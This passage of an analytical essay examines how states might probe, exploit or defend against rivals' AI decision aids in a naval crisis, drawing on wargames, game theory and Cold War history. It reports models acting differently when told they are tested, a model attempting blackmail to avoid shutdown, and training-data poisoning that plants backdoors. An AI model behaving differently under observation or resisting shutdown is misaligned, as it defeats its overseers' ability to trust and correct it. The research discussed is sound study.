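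In the milder scenario, the enemy stirred up a revolt in a border region and sent in security forces. In the severe one, it invaded, moved its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Each team wrote one plan per scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Used the exploit, severe scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
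| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the severe one, about eight teams did, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all of those teams would have it would be well under 1 per cent. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to two or three teams and could easily be luck.

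Players who used the exploit said their main reason was to limit the enemy's ability to launch. In the severe scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling or destroying the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 would have relied on the exploit, 19 would have combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four would have attacked without it. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

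Knowing about their own weakness mostly made players careful. In teams with only the weakness, 60 per cent of players in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the severe one said it held them back from using nuclear weapons, often because they doubted the weapons would work. A few teams reacted more dangerously. One gave lower-ranking commanders authority to retaliate if the enemy attacked the command network, and others planned to automate the launch.

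The teams with both the exploit and the weakness come closest to mutual access. In the milder scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only the exploit used it, and teams that also had the weakness used it about half as often. In the severe scenario this restraint disappeared, and several teams said they had to disable the enemy's network before the enemy disabled theirs.

An exploit that disables missiles reduces the damage the enemy can do, so some of the players' boldness was a sensible response to real power. A forecast of B's advice leaves all of B's weapons working, and B would have no reason to doubt them on learning that A can predict its aid. The players also faced no live opponent. Their overconfidence is the finding most likely to apply to decision aids. They read the same cautious wording about their exploit and their own weakness, yet tended to trust the exploit and assume that they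 could repair the weakness. A's leaders might likewise put too much trust in a forecast from a public model. They might also hurry to use it before B changes models, just as some players worried that their exploit wouldn't last.

### Knowing how much AI the other side uses

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from 2023 that deal with AI more directly. The 29 players, all with at least ten years in national security, advised Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear rival, over Green's ally Orange. One group received an estimate of how extensively Purple used AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much or where it was used. Purple's scripted moves escalated over three rounds, from a standoff to limited strikes to a broad conventional attack.

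CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups for most outcomes. They combined diplomatic, economic and military measures in similar ways, chose similar targets and gave similar estimates of nuclear risk. In the third round, however, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know about it chose harder but still non-nuclear strikes, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

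The two groups may also have differed in the first round. Mid-level moves, which CSIS interprets as probing, made up 60 per cent of the uninformed players' choices and 36 per cent of the informed players'. The uninformed players wanted more reconnaissance to find out how Purple was using AI, but worried that Purple's algorithms would misclassify the reconnaissance as preparations to attack.

With 29 players, the games could easily have missed real differences. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and even if nothing had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

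The informed players learned how much AI Purple had, but not what it would recommend. A is in a similar position when it has learned which model B's staff use but has not yet queried it. The CSIS result seems to conflict with Schneider and colleagues' result, since ignorance made players more aggressive in one game and secret access did so in the other. But CSIS told its informed players that the two sides were evenly matched, while an exploit gave Schneider and colleagues' teams an edge. People may grow calmer when they learn that a rival is their equal and bolder when they think they have found its weak point. Probing could lead A to either conclusion about B.

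### Predicting a predictor

B's aid may also forecast what A will do. To predict the aid's advice, A then has to work out what the aid predicts A will do, which depends on what the aid predicts A expects from B, and so on. Language models can follow at least the first steps of this reasoning. In the nuclear tournament described earlier, Payne found that the players reasoned about their opponents' reasoning without being told to.

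In some games this regress never ends. Suppose A wants to slip a ship past B's only patrol boat, through either a northern or a southern channel. If A expects the patrol in the north, it goes south. If B expects that, it patrols the south, and if A expects that, it goes north. A and B cannot both predict each other perfectly in this game. Each side's best strategy is to choose a channel at random with equal odds, and then nobody can predict its choice correctly more than half the time.

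In the pre-emption example the forecasts confirm themselves, because both sides wait if each expects the other to wait, and both attack if each expects an attack. Fearon thinks two governments should be able to avoid mutual attack by talking if coordination is their only problem. He cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that fear of surprise attack does not feed on itself between rational opponents.

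Most game theory assumes that players are "opaque", meaning that if one changes its mind, the other's choice stays the same. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who think that a change of mind might show. In their example, two firms can each sue the other or leave it alone. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued brings a large loss. With opaque players, both sue. But each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion might leak. If a firm thinks that the other would sue in response to a leak, it should hold back when:

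chance of a leak × loss from being sued > gain from suing

If a party gains 1 by suing and loses 20 by being sued, a more than 5 per cent chance that its plan to sue will leak is enough to deter it. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

Halpern and Pass also avoid the regress. In a theory from the 1960s, each player chose a rule for responding to the other's rule for responding to its own, and so on without limit. They consider only what each player believes the final result would be if it switched strategies. In another approach, called program equilibrium, each side delegates its decision to a program that first reads the other side's program. This can make cooperation stable, but both sides must know both programs, as if A and B had exchanged copies of their fielded aids. Halpern and Pass don't need that assumption.

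But their theory rules out very little. Under it, a choice is irrational only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other choice. In the pre-emption example, waiting leads to a loss of anywhere from 0 to 100 and striking to a loss of 60, so the theory permits both. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) shows that the idea can account for much of the cooperation in experiments with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would earn more by betraying the other, but those experiments are very different from a naval crisis.

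Questioning a public model doesn't make B translucent in this sense, because the answers A has already collected don't change when B's leader changes their mind. A can learn from those answers what B is generally inclined to do, but they give B no reason to fear that a plan to attack will leak.

### If both sides use related models

A's and B's aids may be versions of the same model, or of models trained on much the same text. This could help in one respect. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) describes Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. If two players in identical positions know that they reason alike, they can expect to make the same choice. Each should therefore pick the option that is best when both pick it, which in the pre-emption example is to wait.

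A and B may get different advice, though, because one is blockading and the other is defending, and the models in the nuclear benchmark gave different advice to different countries. Random sampling can also make the two sides' advice differ.

Related models are more likely to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying from different suppliers may therefore bring less variety than it seems. This applies more to factual errors than to decisions about using force, since nearly every pair of models in the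 nuclear benchmark differed on escalation.

Forecasting is closer to what a decision aid does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro calls the three models a single oracle with noise, and cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

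The comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who know nothing might each guess about 30 per cent every time, with independent random scatter of 15 points. If 30 per cent of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.9, because both are badly wrong whenever an event occurs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

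Spiro's other result is more worrying for a crisis. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. If B's aid overstated the chance of an attack by 10 points, it would put that chance at 15 per cent instead of 5 before any warning arrived. A warning from a system with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would then seem 61 per cent likely to be right instead of 32, just enough to justify a strike. A's aid could make the same mistake about B at the same time. Nobody has shown that current models exaggerate the risk of war like this, but both governments could test for it.

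Shared errors do less harm in Fearon's bargaining model, where agreement matters more than accuracy. If both aids put A's chance of winning at 0.7 and the truth is 0.5, a deal is still possible anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. It will be unfair to B but will avoid a war. But if the shared fault is flattery, so that each user gets the forecast they hope for, A and B will each be told they would win, and the bargaining range disappears even though both sides used the same model.

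Asking one model repeatedly is a poor check on any of this. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The same figure gives a rough idea of how shared errors could affect warnings. If each side's aid has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a crisis and the errors are independent, both will give one in about one crisis in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.68, both will do so in about one in 150. The share of crises with at least one false alarm falls from 2.0 to 1.3 per cent, because the alarms tend to coincide. But when they do, both governments believe they are about to be attacked, and neither is calm enough to reassure the other.

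## How does probing change the signals that states send and read?

In a crisis, B wants A to believe that B will protect the island, and A may want B to believe that the ships offshore are not an invasion fleet. If either side has probed a model related to the other's aid, it will compare the other's statements with a forecast it has already made. It can also tailor its own messages to that aid.

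### Talk, costs and signs that nobody meant to send

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. If B privately tells A that it will send escorts, A learns little, because B would have the same reason to say this if it planned to give way. A costly signal is a statement or action that requires a government to give up money, reputation or political support, which it would be less willing to do if it were bluffing.

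*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. In one, a leader sinks costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Suppose state B wants a food route opened, and state A will let the food through if it thinks B is ready to fight for it. The open route is worth 20 to B if B is ready to fight and 5 if it isn't. Calling up reservists at a cost of 10 makes sense only if B is ready to fight, so A can believe the signal. If the call-up cost 2, B would do it either way and A would learn nothing.

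A leader can also tie their own hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down. Suppose B would lose 12 points of value in a war and 5 if it lost the trade, so it would rather lose the trade. If B's leader has promised on television to protect the island, and would lose another 15 points in public support by breaking the promise, B would lose 20 points by backing down and would rather fight. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. The promise changes what B wants to do, so A's old forecast is out of date, and A would have to add the promise to its scenario and query the public model again.

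A 2023 brief from CSET adds two more kinds of cost. The sender bears instalment costs later, as when it commits to keeping AI systems open to verification for years. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as when it invests in models that are easier to interpret.

Cheap talk can be informative. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can damage two states' relationship beyond the issue at hand. If B threatens A over the island, A may start treating B as an enemy on every issue. B has a reason to avoid that if it cares little about the island, so A can learn something about how much B cares from even a private threat.

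The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970 between signals and indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) explains that signals are things an actor says or does to project an image, and they can take little effort. Indices are evidence that observers believe because it seems too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder treats the pair as forerunners of "cheap talk" and "costly signals", but the terms don't match exactly. Calling up reservists to impress A is costly, but it is still a signal in Jervis's sense because it is meant to project an image, while an index can be unintentional.

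In the early 1980s the Soviet army stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review, lists this among the signs that Moscow feared an attack. The sign was persuasive partly because it hurt the Soviet economy and had little propaganda value. But a government that knows its enemy watches for this sign could keep its soldiers from the harvest just to make the enemy think it fears an attack.

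### When the watched side finds out

The public model's answers are direct evidence only about a company's product. They bear on B's intentions only if B's staff use a similar model and its leader listens to the advice. They look like an index of those intentions because B's government didn't write them and A collected them in private.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, and that 90 per cent of resolute governments and 30 per cent of irresolute ones would choose an aid related to a public model that recommends escorts. If A finds that the public model related to B's aid recommends escorts, the chance that B is resolute rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But if an irresolute B learns that A is looking, it could buy the firmer model and let A discover the purchase, while its own staff use another. If such deception raises the share of irresolute governments that look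 firm to 60 per cent, the same finding raises A's estimate only to 60 per cent. If the share reaches 90 per cent, A's estimate stays at 50 per cent, because irresolute governments are then as likely to look firm as resolute ones.

Changing the public model would be harder. The supplier has many other customers, and A may have saved last year's answers, so a sudden shift towards naval action in the model's answers would look suspicious. B could more easily leave the public model alone and rewrite the private instructions of its fielded aid.

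Counterintelligence officers know this problem well. Graves (2026) writes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that a monitoring channel is "only as good as the subject's inability to perform for it". For example, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means.

A language model can appear less willing to go to war when it is tested, even if B does nothing to cause this. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. He created 32 scenarios by setting each of five facts to "low" or "high", and ran each scenario ten times. He then repeated everything with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The average rating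 fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, including by 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which dropped almost to zero.

The sentence not only lowered the ratings but also changed which facts mattered, so A could not correct for it by adding back a fixed amount. The table shows how far the rating moved when each fact went from low to high, in standard deviations so that the two conditions are comparable.

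| Fact | Ordinary prompt | Told it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The small rise for civilian victims could be random variation, but the falls are clear. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models under the ordinary prompt, but for only eight under the other prompt.

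If A unknowingly collected test behaviour, it could therefore plan the wrong blockade. It would conclude that B's aid gives the most weight to civilian deaths, and take great care to avoid them. In ordinary use, the aid might give more weight to whether the escorts would win, in which case adding a few warships would do more to deter B.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were faking. He used a blunt sentence that no analyst would include by accident, and a milder hint might have less effect. But models can suspect a test without being told. Graves describes research in which Anthropic partly translated the internal activity of two Claude models into words. The translations suggested that the models believed they were being tested more often than their written answers showed.

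### Rehearsing a message

Before A announces a naval exercise near the island, its analysts can give the public model several drafts of the announcement and ask what A intends. Suppose the model classifies a vague draft as cover for an invasion in 30 per cent of its answers, and a draft with dates, routes and a return date in 5 per cent. If A really is planning an exercise, it should publish the second draft, which makes both sides safer. But A should also publish that draft if it is planning an invasion, because the model is less likely to identify the plan.

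The effect on B depends on how often A is honest. Suppose that A is about to attack in 50 of 1,000 crises, and that without rehearsal B's aid classifies 10 per cent of honest announcements and half of dishonest ones as hostile. With rehearsal, it classifies only 2 per cent of either kind as hostile.

| | Without rehearsal | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest announcements that look hostile | 95 | 19 |
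| Attacks that look harmless | 25 | 49 |
| Chance of attack when the announcement looks harmless | 2.8% | 5% |

Rehearsal removes 76 false alarms and hides 24 more attacks. It also makes the announcement worthless as evidence, because B would have held the 5 per cent belief in the last row without reading it. B should then rely on evidence that A cannot change by rewording a statement, such as the number of landing craft in port.

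There is no public evidence that a government has rehearsed diplomatic messages on a rival's model. The closest parallel is wargaming. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot how armed forces could use such systems, and the output included simulating an adversary's reactions and practising negotiation. Further questions produced the caveats that language models also generate nonsense and have trouble with complex scenarios. A chatbot's suggestions are poor evidence of what armies do, but the idea is obvious enough that some have probably tried it.

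Rehearsal might help most with conciliatory messages, which are easy to miss. If A quietly withdraws two of its ten ships overnight as a first step towards a settlement, an experienced diplomat might recognise the gesture, but an aid working from ship-tracking data might report that A is regrouping. Elbaum and Panter, whose de-escalation prompt made a small model much less likely to escalate, think that interpreting an adversary's intentions takes human insight and empathy, and that leaders in a crisis often need to see the situation as their opponents do.

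*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, similarly warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the human signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. The researchers list this as an implication they drew, not as a result of their wargame. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players did not intend. Players also signaled resolve by setting their systems to different levels of autonomy, which would be hard to do in a real crisis because outsiders cannot see a software setting.

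RAND's warning predates today's language models, and newer evidence is more encouraging. The models in League and Dawson's games kept choosing ways to de-escalate until one side had a set goal. A model may therefore choose to de-escalate when its instructions leave room for it. State A could test how the public model interprets its overnight withdrawal under several guesses at B's instructions. If the model interprets the withdrawal as a concession only when told to avoid war, A would be wise to send a diplomat to explain it as well.

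### Discounting a sincere warning

A 2024 article from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that planners in Beijing or Pyongyang might discount American words, and even American signalling actions, if they believe AI can predict what the United States will do. Bluffing would become difficult. The article cites a December 2023 Chinese military research paper that described experiments aimed at outwitting opposing forces with commercial language models, identified as Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. The experiments show interest in prediction but give little indication of whether any Chinese leader would trust the results. The article also accepts that accurate forecasts could strengthen deterrence by making the danger of war clear.

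Some discounting is sensible. Suppose B is three times as likely to issue a public warning if it means to fight as if it doesn't. If A's forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that B would fight, the warning should raise it to 75 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent should rise to 25 per cent, and a forecast of 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent, which gives A little reason to change its plans.

If A's initial estimate of the chance that B means to fight is too low, A may dismiss a strong warning. Suppose A's analysts put the chance at 1 per cent because the public model almost never recommends force, but B's aid has different instructions and the right figure is 20 per cent. B then recalls its fleet from a distant exercise, which is nine times as likely if it means to fight as if it doesn't. A raises its estimate to only 8 per cent and keeps its ships in place. Had it started at 20 per cent,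 it would have reached 69 per cent. Adding the recall to the scenario and asking the public model again might help, but only if the model reacts to it as B's own staff would.

If A doubts that B will fight, B may send stronger signals. To raise A's estimate that B will fight from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, B needs a signal that is nine times as likely to come from a government that means to fight as from one that does not. If A starts at 1 per cent, the signal must be 99 times as likely. Few steps short of fighting are that convincing, and those that come close, such as loading live missiles, look like preparations to attack. A's confidence in its forecast can therefore push B towards moves that raise the risk of pre-emption.

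Probing weakens reassurance in the same way. If A's probing suggests that B's aid often recommends striking first, A will put little trust in B's promise to hold fire, even if B's leader has already rejected the advice. B could make the promise more believable by moving its missiles out of range, but it would then be weaker if A attacked.

Trusted assumptions can lead officials to misread signals even without a computer. Before October 1973, Israeli intelligence held that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had air superiority, and that Syria wouldn't attack alone. Graves recounts that Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but these assumptions made the reports seem less important than they were. Claude's low assessment of GPT-5.2's threats had a similar effect in Payne's tournament. A language model's forecast could also affect how officials read signals. An official who has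 seen 10,000 answers and a neat percentage may find the forecast even harder to doubt than a colleague's opinion.

### Seeding the text that models learn from

Language models learn from public text, so a state can try to change their behaviour by publishing documents that end up in their training data. Computer scientists call this poisoning. They long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

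*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a government might adapt a model to its own needs.

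The finding is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Changing a model's general advice on blockades is a different and probably harder task, because the planted text has to outweigh everything else people have written about blockades. There may be much less existing text on a narrow question. If only a few dozen articles discuss how B's coastguard reacts when someone inspects its fuel tankers, a few hundred new ones could become most of what a model learns about it.

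In 2025 researchers who track disinformation also described a network of pro-Russian websites that publishes enormous numbers of articles, few of which attract human readers. They suspected that the articles were meant for chatbots, which can absorb them in training or find them through web search. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims and whether the network was intended to influence them. The sites spread general political falsehoods, and there is no evidence that they have changed the advice of any military decision aid.

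For decades, states have shaped the text that AI models now learn from, without having such models in mind. If Panda and Reddie are right about why models escalate, every nuclear power has already given them a more aggressive picture of itself than its own officials hold.

The stories that influence a model don't need to come from states. Graves reports that Anthropic traced a model's attempt to blackmail a fictional executive partly to the many stories in its training text about AIs that resist shutdown. She asks what other popular narratives might be influencing the analysis that such models produce for intelligence agencies.

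Deliberate seeding would make the public model's answers less like an index and more like a signal. B could publish exercises, doctrine and historical essays in which it always breaks blockades, and A's analysts might later be impressed by how firm the resulting model's answers are. B could also probe each new release to check whether the material had changed its answers.

Either side could mislead its own aid while trying to mislead its rival's, because rival developers collect much of the same public text. If A floods the web with articles arguing that blockades end peacefully, those articles may skew the predictions of both B's aid and its own. A's staff would then tell its leaders that the blockade is safe, based on arguments that A invented.

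### What the questions give away

Probing reveals something about the side that does it. A's analysts vary the details they think matter, so a log of their questions would show that A is considering a blockade, that it may use coastguard ships, and that it worries about how B will react to deaths. The company that runs the model can see this log, and the company's government may be able to obtain it.

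Defense Opinion's *An Emerging Risk* argues that officers' prompts to commercial chatbots add up to a "cognitive fingerprint". In its example, a student at a military college asks how China would respond to an exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The question hints at an option under discussion, and the follow-up questions show how the officer thinks about it. The article compares this to stealing signs in American football, where a team that decodes enough play-calls learns its opponent's habits as well as the next play.

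The Defense Opinion article documents no case of an adversary collecting military prompts. Its closest example is from 2023, when Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT and the company banned such tools. The Pentagon has since given its staff a protected service, Gemini for Government. The article supports this step but notes that gathering more of the military's questions in one place makes them a more valuable target.

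Even a complete log would be ambiguous. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any month that A is seriously planning a blockade. If it is, a burst of blockade questions appears 80 per cent of the time. If it isn't, students, journalists and wargamers produce a similar burst 20 per cent of the time. When B sees a burst, the chance that A is planning a blockade rises only to:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.08

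B could do better if it knew which accounts belonged to A's navy. But once A knows that B reads the logs, A can ask 10,000 questions about a blockade it does not intend to mount, either to frighten B or to distract it from a different plan. A can put its real questions to an open-weight model instead.

### The Soviet computer that measured the balance of power

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model to warn of an American surprise attack. The wider warning effort was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes the model.

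The model combined 40,000 weighted data points, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Specialists considered the country safe at 60 and preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it was 45. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received results every month. Nearly all of its senior members had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a number from a computer appealed to them.

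KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A new American missile would therefore count as a step towards war, even if Washington meant it as a defensive signal. NATO presented the Pershing II, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, as a response to Soviet missiles already aimed at Europe. Its range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres. The board didn't know the model's individual inputs, but if they included an error like that, the balance would have looked worse for Moscow than it was.

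Washington had little idea that Moscow was assessing its behaviour in this way. The FBI didn't notice that the KGB had set up a large RYAN unit inside its American station. The bureau later observed that American agencies had given some double agents material that Moscow could have taken as evidence of a planned first strike. This deception may have fed Soviet fears of the attack that RYAN was meant to detect. The episode suggests why CSIS expects intelligence about how rivals use AI in crisis decisions to become much more valuable.

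American officials also struggled to read Soviet signals. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, chose not to raise the alert level in response. The board thought he was right but had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The following year, American intelligence analysts concluded in two estimates that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. President Reagan was less sure. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes him asking his ambassador whether Soviet leaders truly feared the United States or whether it was all "huffing and puffing".

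Historians still dispute how frightened those leaders were. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses archives from the former Warsaw Pact to argue that RYAN was an unfinished research project in 1983. The KGB had sent its first instructions to some foreign stations only that February. The proposed signs of war included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock, and the allies didn't settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

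Miles also points out that the story of a near-war rests mostly on one defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and that Soviet memoirs don't mention the exercise. Miles's evidence comes from the Soviet side, which makes it stronger than American guesses about what the Soviets believed, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The board admitted that it didn't know how far the computer influenced the Politburo, and it found no link between the model and any military plan. The claim that RYAN nearly started a war is therefore weak. The evidence that Washington misunderstood how Moscow was interpreting American signals is much better, because it comes from American records and doesn't depend on how close war was.

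If American analysts had been able to query a copy of the Soviet model, they could have checked in advance whether the new missiles would lower its figure from 45 to below the danger mark of 40. They could also have worked out how to prepare an attack without changing the figure. If the KGB had known they were looking, it would have had good reason to let them find a copy that differed from the real model.

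## What can states do about it, and what does each remedy cost?

B's staff know that A may be probing a publicly available model related to their aid. They could hide what makes the aid different, consult several models, leave some choices to chance, restrict what the aid may recommend, limit its influence on the leader, or tell A part of what it would advise. The first and last of these remedies conflict, because if A can't work out what B's aid will recommend, A can't exploit the advice but can't be deterred or reassured by it either.

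### Keeping the aid secret

B can run the aid on an isolated network, give it private instructions and tune it on classified material. Security rules often require the isolated network anyway. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) notes that cloud-based models don't suit such networks because they might send sensitive data over public channels. Private instructions do more to hide the advice, and staff can rewrite them in an afternoon.

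Even when B keeps its aid secret, A can still base a forecast on the public model's answers, and may believe it. In the earlier example, A guessed at B's instructions and estimated a 21 per cent chance that the aid would recommend opening fire. If the true figure was 40 per cent, A would be in more danger than it realised. If it was 2 per cent, A might stay at home out of misplaced fear. Secrecy therefore helps B when its aid is less likely to recommend firing than the public model suggests, but when the aid is more likely to do so, secrecy can lead A into a war that neither side wants.

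B can tell which case it is in by running the same few hundred scenarios through both models. If they agree 95 per cent of the time, the private instructions hide very little, and B should plan as if A had a copy of the aid. If the fielded aid recommends force much more often, B has a reason to warn A more plainly.

Secrecy also makes the aid harder to use well. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to disappoint in action because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. An aid that only a dozen cleared officers have tried has the same problem. Few people will have had a chance to notice its mistakes, and the outside researchers who study how models escalate can't examine it.

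### Using several models

B could put each question to three models from different developers. Whether this makes B harder to predict depends on how its staff combine the answers. If each model independently recommends escorts 70 per cent of the time and B follows the majority, B will choose escorts 78 per cent of the time. This makes B slightly easier to predict, because voting cancels out some of the random variation. If the models instead recommend escorts 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, and B's staff pick one model at random and follow it, A has only a 50 per cent chance of predicting B's choice, even if it has measured each model accurately.

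Several models offer better protection against a hidden blind spot, like the one that let amateurs beat KataGo. If A finds a trick that misleads one of three models nine times in ten and each of the other two one time in ten, it will mislead a majority only about 17 per cent of the time. That assumes the models fail independently, and Kim and colleagues' work on shared errors suggests they often won't.

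In a difficult crisis the three models may well disagree, and an admiral who wants to fight can then cite whichever one supports him. B could instead treat disagreement as a warning that the question is hard and have people decide it, but that takes time B may not have.

### Leaving some choices to chance

The case for random advice comes from game theory, not from trials of decision aids. In the earlier example, A wants to slip a ship past B's only patrol boat. Suppose getting through is worth 3 to A by the northern channel and 1 by the southern, and meeting the patrol is worth 0. If B always patrols the north, A goes south and gains 1. If B instead chooses at random each day, with a 75% chance of patrolling the north and a 25% chance of patrolling the south, A gains an average of 0.75 by either route. Any other odds would let A average more.

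B could even publish those odds, because knowing them doesn't help A. This gives a fair lottery an advantage over private instructions, which stop working once they leak. The US Coast Guard began using randomised schedules for harbour patrols in Boston in 2011.

The variation already present in a language model is a poor substitute for a deliberate lottery, because nobody chose its odds and they apply to everything the model might recommend, including opening fire. B's staff would have to list the options they could accept and then draw lots among those. This suits patrol routes and sailing times. A lottery also prevents A from taking small steps in complete safety just short of a fixed line. But it is a bad way to decide whether B will hold fire if A's ships turn back, since B wants A to be certain that it will. A leader who draws again whenever the result looks unwise will also bring back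 the pattern that the lottery was supposed to remove.

### Limiting what the aid may recommend

CSET advises armed forces to use AI for narrow questions that suit it, leave problems such as judging an adversary's intent to people, and consider barring AI from some areas altogether. B might use its aid to count A's ships and estimate how long the island's grain will last, but forbid using it to judge whether A is bluffing or to recommend an attack. This lowers the risk that a false alarm or a strange answer will lead B to strike first. It also leaves A less to forecast, because B's officers will no longer see AI advice on opening fire that A could predict from the public model.

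A can exploit any limit on B's aid that it knows about. For example, if the aid is not allowed to recommend force, and B's officers choose only from the options it lists, A can expect B's first response to be mild.

Limits on single recommendations also do little to prevent gradual escalation. An aid that may only recommend one step up at a time can still take B up ten steps in ten days. Transcend's *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (2026) describes wargames between AI models in which no single move was alarming but the overall direction was. It argues that current safety rules govern each action but that nothing governs the overall path, and it says there is no solution yet. A partial remedy might be to have a person compare the aid's latest recommendation with where the crisis stood a week ago, as well as with where it stood yesterday.

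### Keeping the decision independent

B's leader could write down a provisional decision before seeing the aid's advice. If the leader then changes it, the staff can see how much the aid mattered. A's forecast also gets worse, since its accuracy depends on how far the leader defers to the aid. Like the lottery, this works even if A knows the leader is doing it.

Experiments give another reason to do this. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments, which were fully reliable. Horowitz recommends more training for users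 at every level, including senior policymakers. CSET also recommends that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will rely on, so that they have seen those systems fail.

Staff may already have used a model to write the leader's papers, so B would also need at least one briefing that people had prepared without AI. A leader who thinks independently may reject good advice, as Kahn and colleagues' cadets seem to have done. A firm aid also does less to deter A if A knows that the leader decides without it.

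### When it pays to reveal

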